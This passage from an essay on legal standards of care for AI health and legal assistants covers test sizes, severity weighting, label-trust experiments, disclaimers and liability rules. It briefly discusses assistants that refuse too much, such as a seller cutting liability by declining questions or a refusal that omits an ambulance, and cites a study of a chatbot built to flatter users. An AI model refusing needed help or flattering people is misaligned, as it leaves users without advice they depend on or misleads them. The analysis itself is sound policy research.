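|---|---|---|
| An average doctor answering the same messages | 50 | Passes narrowly |
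| The best tool available | 10 | Fails, with 30 avoidable misses |
| What the users would otherwise have done | 200 | Passes easily, with 160 fewer misses |

The average professional is the most natural benchmark for a product named after a profession, and it is close to the one negligence law uses. But it may become too easy to beat. AI systems have already outscored practising lawyers on a legal research test while failing about a quarter of it. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians rated health workers' answers as safer when a GPT model helped the workers. The clinicians agreed only moderately about safety, though, so the professional benchmark is uncertain.

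Comparing a product with the best available tool encourages improvement, but the standard changes with every release, and the best tool on one measure can be poor on another. Fable 5 was the most accurate model on the exam questions it answered but the worst once refusals counted. Specialised products may also set a higher standard for safety than for general quality. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* reports that MedGPT, a medical model, scored well on safety and effectiveness, while every general model tested scored lower on safety than on effectiveness.

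The best way to judge whether a product does any good is to compare it with what users would otherwise have done, but that differs from person to person. A man who is alone at night and can't afford a doctor might have gone to bed, while another might have called a nurse who misses only ten emergencies in 1,000, in which case the assistant is worse for him. Advertising affects this comparison because a seller that convincingly advertises its assistant as a source of medical advice will attract more people who would otherwise have called a professional.

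The average doctor is the fairest minimum standard for an AI system marketed as a health assistant. Users' alternatives matter more when a regulator is deciding whether to withdraw a flawed product, since doing so could leave many people worse off.

### How large a test has to be

A seller might test its assistant on 300 emergencies, find no errors and announce that it never misses one. If the true error rate were 1%, the assistant would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, the seller would need about 3,000 cases without an error.

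Even a 0.1% error rate can mean many injured people. It means 1,000 errors in a million answers. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about their health asked one question a week, it would mean 300,000 errors a week.

The trials must also be independent, because a seller that tested 300 rewordings of one heart attack case would learn little about how the system handles other emergencies. The 52% figure for ChatGPT Health has the same weakness.

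Small samples leave a wide range of possible error rates. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, six of ChatGPT's 40 answers (15%) raised a safety concern, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.1% to 29.1%. Small samples can also hide differences in safety between products. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which covers nerve pain caused by diabetes, found that 5% of ChatGPT's answers and 15% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, were unsafe. The overall comparison of five chatbots found no statistically significant difference, but the researchers warn that this does not prove the chatbots are equally safe.

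### Weighting errors by severity

The same study shows why a single error rate is not enough. Of 300 answers, 28 were unsafe, and the researchers classed 10 of these as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as major. Suppose a minor error counts as 1, a moderate one as 10 and a major one as 100. The 28 errors then total 730, of which the 6 major ones account for 600. Another 300 answers with 28 minor errors would have the same 9.3% error rate but a total of only 28.

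The weights are open to dispute, and a seller that chose its own could make almost any product look safe. Separate limits for each level of severity are harder to manipulate, because a product can't make up for missed heart attacks by improving its advice about heartburn. A health assistant might have to keep minor errors below 5%, moderate ones below 1% and major ones below 0.1%. To show that it met the 0.1% limit, the seller would need about 3,000 independent cases with no major errors.

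## Should the advertised purpose set the standard? Arguments and alternatives

Someone has to pay for those 3,000 test cases. The argument for letting the advertised purpose set the standard is that the seller should pay, and it has three premises:

1. A professional label makes people rely on an AI system more than they otherwise would.
2. The seller chooses the label and profits from it.
3. The seller can test the system for the named job more cheaply than users can.

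If all three claims are true, a company that puts "Health" in a product's name creates a risk, earns money from it and can reduce it at the lowest cost, so it should be responsible for how well the product handles health questions. A clinic that runs a general model under a nurse's name is in the same position because it chose that label. Most of the argument depends on the claim about reliance, which has the weakest evidence.

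### Whether a label makes people trust an answer more

In the most direct test, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which someone asked for medical advice. They told each participant that the adviser was a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Averaged over the chest-pain and cholesterol scenarios, participants rated the human nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, ChatGPT's 3.21 and the AI nurse's 3.13. The difference between the two AI systems was not statistically significant. Participants were also no more inclined to think that the patient should follow the AI nurse's advice than ChatGPT's.

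The experiment may understate the effect of a real label. Each participant saw only one adviser, so nobody could compare the AI nurse with ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also famous and the AI nurse was new to everyone, which may have hidden some of the label's effect. ChatGPT Health has both the famous name and the label.

The label did seem to matter to people who distrust doctors. The more strongly participants agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do", the more competent they thought the AI nurse was (a correlation of 0.18). Their opinion of ChatGPT showed no such pattern. The effect is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. But people who distrust doctors are probably less likely to check advice with one, so even a small effect could do harm.

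Claims about human involvement have clearer effects than claims about specialisation. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, people trusted an AI skin app more when a dermatologist supervised it, and the added trust made them more willing to follow its advice. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found a smaller effect. Readers gave health information an average trust score of 3.80 when it was labelled as human and 3.67 when it was labelled as AI. Who actually wrote the text made a larger difference, with AI-written text scoring 3.85 and human-written text 3.62, whatever the label. If this pattern holds for real products, OpenAI's statement about its 260 physicians may affect trust more than the word "Health" does.

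A label's effect on trust can also depend on whether the answer is accurate. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), an experiment with 100 participants, the label "Doctor" raised trust in accurate AI answers but not in inaccurate ones.

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, found a much larger effect, but the effect of the most official label contradicted the argument. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock conversations with a chatbot that gave the same advice in four voices. Half the answers were wrong, and each worker said whether she would follow the advice. The table combines results for routine and difficult questions.

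| Voice of the chatbot | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| A fellow health worker's story | 34 of 36 | 24 of 28 |
| What most local health workers do | 20 of 29 | 23 of 29 |
| Neutral | 18 of 33 | 21 of 25 |
| The state health department | 2 of 25 | 35 of 39 |

The official voice made the workers more careful. Some explained that its formal tone made them slow down and compare the answer with what they already knew. But they had about 15 years' experience on average to draw on. The man with chest pain has no such experience, and an official voice might persuade him. The numbers are also small, and the workers were judging screenshots instead of using a live system.

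Most of this research measures how people react to an answer after they receive it. An advertisement may have its main effect earlier, when someone decides whether to type their symptoms into an app or call a nurse. A proper test would offer people a health assistant and a general one and record what they did about their symptoms. Even research on wrong answers has often studied other features. Several earlier experiments listed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) varied the warnings or explanations that came with an answer, but not who the adviser claimed to be.

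The evidence that a specialist label increases reliance is weak, but that doesn't help sellers of general assistants. If people trust ChatGPT about chest pain as much as they would trust an AI nurse, that is a reason to raise the standard for ChatGPT rather than lower it for the AI nurse.

### Disclaimers and expert personas

Experiments give little support to a seller who argues that a disclaimer cancels any extra trust the label creates. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. Telling them they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. Stronger warnings, which disclosed the flattery or its effects, lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did little to reduce the chatbot's influence. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that a disclaimer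 about uncertain training data had no significant effect on trust among 508 people reading a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about common symptoms. People's willingness to seek a second opinion varied about as much among answers with a disclaimer as among those without one. This is weak evidence about disclaimers, because they differed in wording and the researchers did not vary them independently of the answers' accuracy. The survey is more useful on whether people notice mistakes. When asked whether an inaccurate answer about chest pain was accurate, only 42% disagreed, while 27% agreed and the rest were neutral.

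Telling a model that it is an expert can make its answers less accurate, which makes the label harder to defend. A clinic can tell a general model in its system prompt that it is an experienced cardiac nurse, and some developers hope that such a persona will draw out better medical knowledge. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a model with an expert persona scored 68.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The same model scored higher without the persona, both overall and in all four subject categories. Personas did help with safety, as a "Safety Monitor" persona made the model refuse more attempts to get harmful output from it, with a gain of 17.7% on one benchmark.

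*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) is more favourable. It tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small overall differences, with the best results in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. But language models graded the answers and may have favoured a professional style. The researchers concluded that personas mainly change the character of a response and do not broadly improve the model's ability.

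Users may also like an expert style. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed its reasoning as an expert would, and one participant wrote that its "professional nature" made them more willing to follow it. A clinic that gives a general model a nurse persona could therefore increase patients' trust without making the advice more accurate.

### What the seller gains and what testing costs

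The seller chooses the label and profits from it, and the Indian study shows why the profit matters. Wadhwa and colleagues also asked the health workers which chatbot they preferred. The one that told stories about fellow workers won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the health department's won 11. A company that chose its chatbot's persona by customer preference would have picked the storytelling one, whose wrong advice workers almost always followed.

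The seller's advantage in testing is largest for medical advice. Suppose a clinician charges $50 to write and check one test case. A set of 3,000 cases would cost $150,000, or 1.5 cents per user if the system has ten million users. No user could run such a test, and the survey about chest pain suggests that many users can't recognise a wrong answer.

The advantage is smaller for legal citations, which lawyers can check themselves. But if 10,000 lawyers each spend five minutes a day checking citations, that adds up to more than 800 hours. The seller could do much of that work once, by building a tool that confirms a case exists before showing it.

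### Whether sellers would avoid the label

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds it reasonable at first glance to hold an AI agent developed or adapted for one field to a higher standard than a general agent working in that field. He draws an analogy with the American law on people who act on behalf of others, which takes an agent's special skills into account when judging how careful the agent was. The serious problem he identifies is that large developers such as OpenAI and Google might then avoid building specialised agents, leaving the work to poorer companies whose products are less reliable and less safe.

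Kolt's test depends on how a company built the system. If the standard depended on advertising instead, the company could avoid the standard by renaming its specialised product. The product's benefits would remain, but users would learn less about what it is good at.

The large developers do not seem deterred so far, and several have launched health or legal products since Kolt wrote. This is only weak evidence against his warning, because no court has yet held any of them to a professional's standard, and they may be counting on their disclaimers.

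Part of the answer is in Kolt's own article, where he proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to pay for it. Under this proposal, if a start-up built a symptom checker on OpenAI's model, OpenAI might share the liability, so leaving the health market to start-ups would not fully protect it. OpenAI could still refuse to supply those start-ups.

A seller might also leave the product unchanged but describe it only as an assistant. If the standard depended on advertising alone, someone like Scott Winters would then have little to rely on. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating some very broad descriptions as including high-risk uses. A more general solution is to hold the seller responsible for uses it should expect, whatever it calls the product.

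Another objection is that some users never see the advertising. A man's daughter might install a health assistant on his phone and tell him to ask it about his chest. If he had to prove that he relied on an advertisement, he would probably lose. But the company's claims may have persuaded his daughter, and the product's name is on his screen. A standard based on what the company told the public would protect him even if he never read it. The objection is still a reason for researchers to be careful with label experiments. Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the adviser, so their results describe only people who had noticed the label.

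### Liability, price and access

A stricter standard could also make advice more expensive or harder to get. Suppose one in ten million health answers leads to a $1 million payment. That adds ten cents to the cost of each answer, or $5.20 a year for someone who asks one question a week. A subscriber who pays $20 a month would hardly notice, but a free user pays no subscription that could cover it. The seller might therefore restrict health answers on free accounts first, and many people who can't afford a doctor use those accounts.

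Liability can also discourage professionals from using a helpful system. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, analyse this mathematically for an American rule against discrimination in clinical algorithms. Their model has these assumptions:

- An AI firm chooses how accurate its system will be for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group.
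- A physician knows both accuracy figures and decides, patient by patient, whether to consult the system.
- Each patient needs one of two treatments, and only the right one has any benefit.
- The physician pays a penalty if she follows a wrong recommendation for a disadvantaged patient and the system is less accurate for that group.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. It leaves out the physician's fees and the cost of using the system. Suppose the right treatment is worth 100, the penalty is 200 and the system is right for 90% of disadvantaged patients. Without the penalty, the physician benefits from consulting the system whenever she is less than 90% sure which treatment is right. With the penalty, following the system costs her 20 on average (a 10% chance of paying 200), so she consults it only when she is less than 70% sure.

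In the model, the probability she first gives to one of the treatments is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. Her use of the system therefore drops from 80% of these patients to 40%. If the firm then raises the system's accuracy for these patients to 96%, she uses it for 76% of them.

In the full model too, physicians first use the system less for disadvantaged patients as the penalty rises. They then use it more, because the firm invests in accuracy for that group or makes the system equally accurate for everyone. Requiring equal accuracy by law can leave both groups worse off. In many cases the firm complies by making the system much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the other. Fees for using AI can then encourage physicians to use it inappropriately.

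Luan and colleagues leave out malpractice, and in their model the physician rather than the seller pays the penalty. They therefore can't predict what a higher standard for sellers would do. A seller that paid for injuries directly would have a reason to improve its product even if nobody stopped using it. But their model is a reason for caution about a moderate penalty, which may be large enough to discourage use but too small to make the firm improve the system.

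A seller can also reduce its liability by having its system decline more questions. Courts could limit this by treating a harmful refusal as a failure too. A health assistant that refused to discuss chest pressure and did not mention an ambulance would then breach the standard, as would one that advised rest. This works less well for the tenant with an eviction notice, because a legal assistant that sends her to a lawyer she can't afford has technically escalated her case to a professional.

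### Four other ways to set the standard

The standard could depend on something other than advertising. The table shows what a court would ask about the man who had a heart attack after an assistant told him to rest.

| Basis of the standard | Question for the court | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable use | Should the seller have expected questions about chest pain? | Doesn't say how well the system must perform |
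| Measured capability | Can this system normally recognise such symptoms? | Demands least of the worst system |
| Conduct in the conversation | Did the system act as an adviser, and did it ask and warn as a good one would? | A seller can improve the manner without improving the advice |
| Strict liability | Did the wrong advice cause the injury? | Encourages sending too many people to hospital |

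A standard based on foreseeable use would give the man the same protection whichever assistant he opened. Kolt doubts that liability should depend on foreseeability when AI agents behave so unpredictably. That is a good objection when an agent does something nobody has seen before, but it matters less here, because a company can expect its assistant to miss some emergencies without knowing which ones. The harder problem is that people also ask general assistants about taxes, boilers and wild mushrooms. A seller could hardly meet a specialist's standard in every field, so this approach needs a way to decide how much care to require in each.

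If measured capability alone set the standard, the six general models that did better than ChatGPT Health on the asthma case would, oddly, have to meet a higher standard than ChatGPT Health. Sellers would also have a reason to avoid measuring their products' performance. Test results are more useful as evidence of what a careful seller could have achieved.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that courts should look at the record of the interaction. When a person acts on a diagnosis or legal authority that an AI system supplies, Yao draws on the law of professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation. This covers both the man who rests because a chatbot advised it and the lawyer who cites a case that one invented, whatever the product is called. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would also require developers to build systems that check their limits, disclose uncertainty, confirm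 important steps and keep records.

This approach works best for the assistant that answers yes when a patient asks whether he is talking to someone qualified. Yao notes that a California law, AB 316, already prevents a company from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, so the company could not escape liability just because nobody wrote the answer. But conduct can mislead a court. If courts rewarded cautious wording, sellers would add "probably" to bad advice, and users might not notice, since participants in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

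Strict liability for every harmful mistake would go further than product liability, because the man would not have to prove a defect. This has the advantage that a court doesn't have to decide how accurate the system should have been. The seller pays for the injuries, so it has a reason to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. But people with heartburn who are sent to an emergency department for the night have little to sue for, so the seller would pay for every missed heart attack and almost no unnecessary trips, and would make its assistant far too cautious. The seller would also have to pay when a good clinician who saw only the same messages would have made the same mistake.

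### A floor that advertising can raise

A combined rule would base a minimum standard of care on foreseeable use and let advertising raise that standard but never lower it. For any question the seller should expect, the minimum would depend on how much harm a bad answer could do and how easily the user could check it. The court would then look at the product's name, marketing and instructions together. If they promised an ordinary user more than the minimum, the seller would have to meet that higher standard.

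The rule would often protect the two men with chest pain equally. Their symptoms are so well known that the floor alone would require both assistants to tell them to call an ambulance, and the word "Health" adds little to that duty.

The advertised purpose matters more when recognising the danger takes some medical skill. ChatGPT Health invites users to connect their medical records, so it should recognise that a rising carbon dioxide level is dangerous during an asthma attack. A general assistant might meet the minimum standard by saying that it can't safely interpret the figure and that a severe attack needs emergency care.

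In the lawyer's case, the minimum standard might bar a general assistant from presenting a citation as real if it had not looked up the case. A product advertised for legal research should also check that the case supports the point. The doctoral student could likewise expect the minimum from a general assistant and more care from a scientific writing tool. Whether the lawyer could recover the amount of a fine would still depend on how the law treats financial loss.

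Under this rule, a clear and consistent disclaimer could limit the duties that advertising adds. For example, OpenAI could say that its health product doesn't interpret laboratory results, provided that the product then declined to interpret them. But no disclaimer could excuse telling the man with chest pain to rest. Excusing that would be unfair, and the experiments suggest that disclaimers do little to change what people do with advice.

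The combined rule resolves the objection about sellers who describe their products vaguely and weakens the one about sellers who avoid specialised labels. A company that drops the word "Health" gains less because it still has to meet the floor. Some incentive remains, since a company that openly sells an assistant for recognising emergencies would still owe a higher standard of care than a competitor that sells the same assistant for "everyday questions".

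Courts could reduce that penalty by holding a company to the performance it advertises. Suppose the floor requires an assistant to recognise 97% of typical heart attacks, and a company truthfully advertises 98%. It should have to deliver 98%, not perfection. The additional percentage point is a small extra obligation in return for advertising a figure that buyers can compare. If a competitor promised "support that people can trust", the court would have to decide what that means, and it might expect more than 98%.

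Setting the minimum standard is the hardest part. If it is too high, sellers will stop answering questions from people who have no other source of help, and if it is too low, the standard of care will again depend almost entirely on the product's label. Judges could set the minimum case by case, but that would take years, and many people would be injured in the meantime. A medical regulator could publish a short list of emergencies that any widely used assistant must recognise, with a maximum rate of false alarms for each, and add to the list as systems improve. Legal advice is harder to regulate this way, because the right answer depends on the jurisdiction and a refusal may leave a tenant, for example, without any help. A reasonable minimum might require only that the assistant identify the deadline on the tenant's notice, or say clearly that it can't, and tell the tenant where to find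 free legal help.
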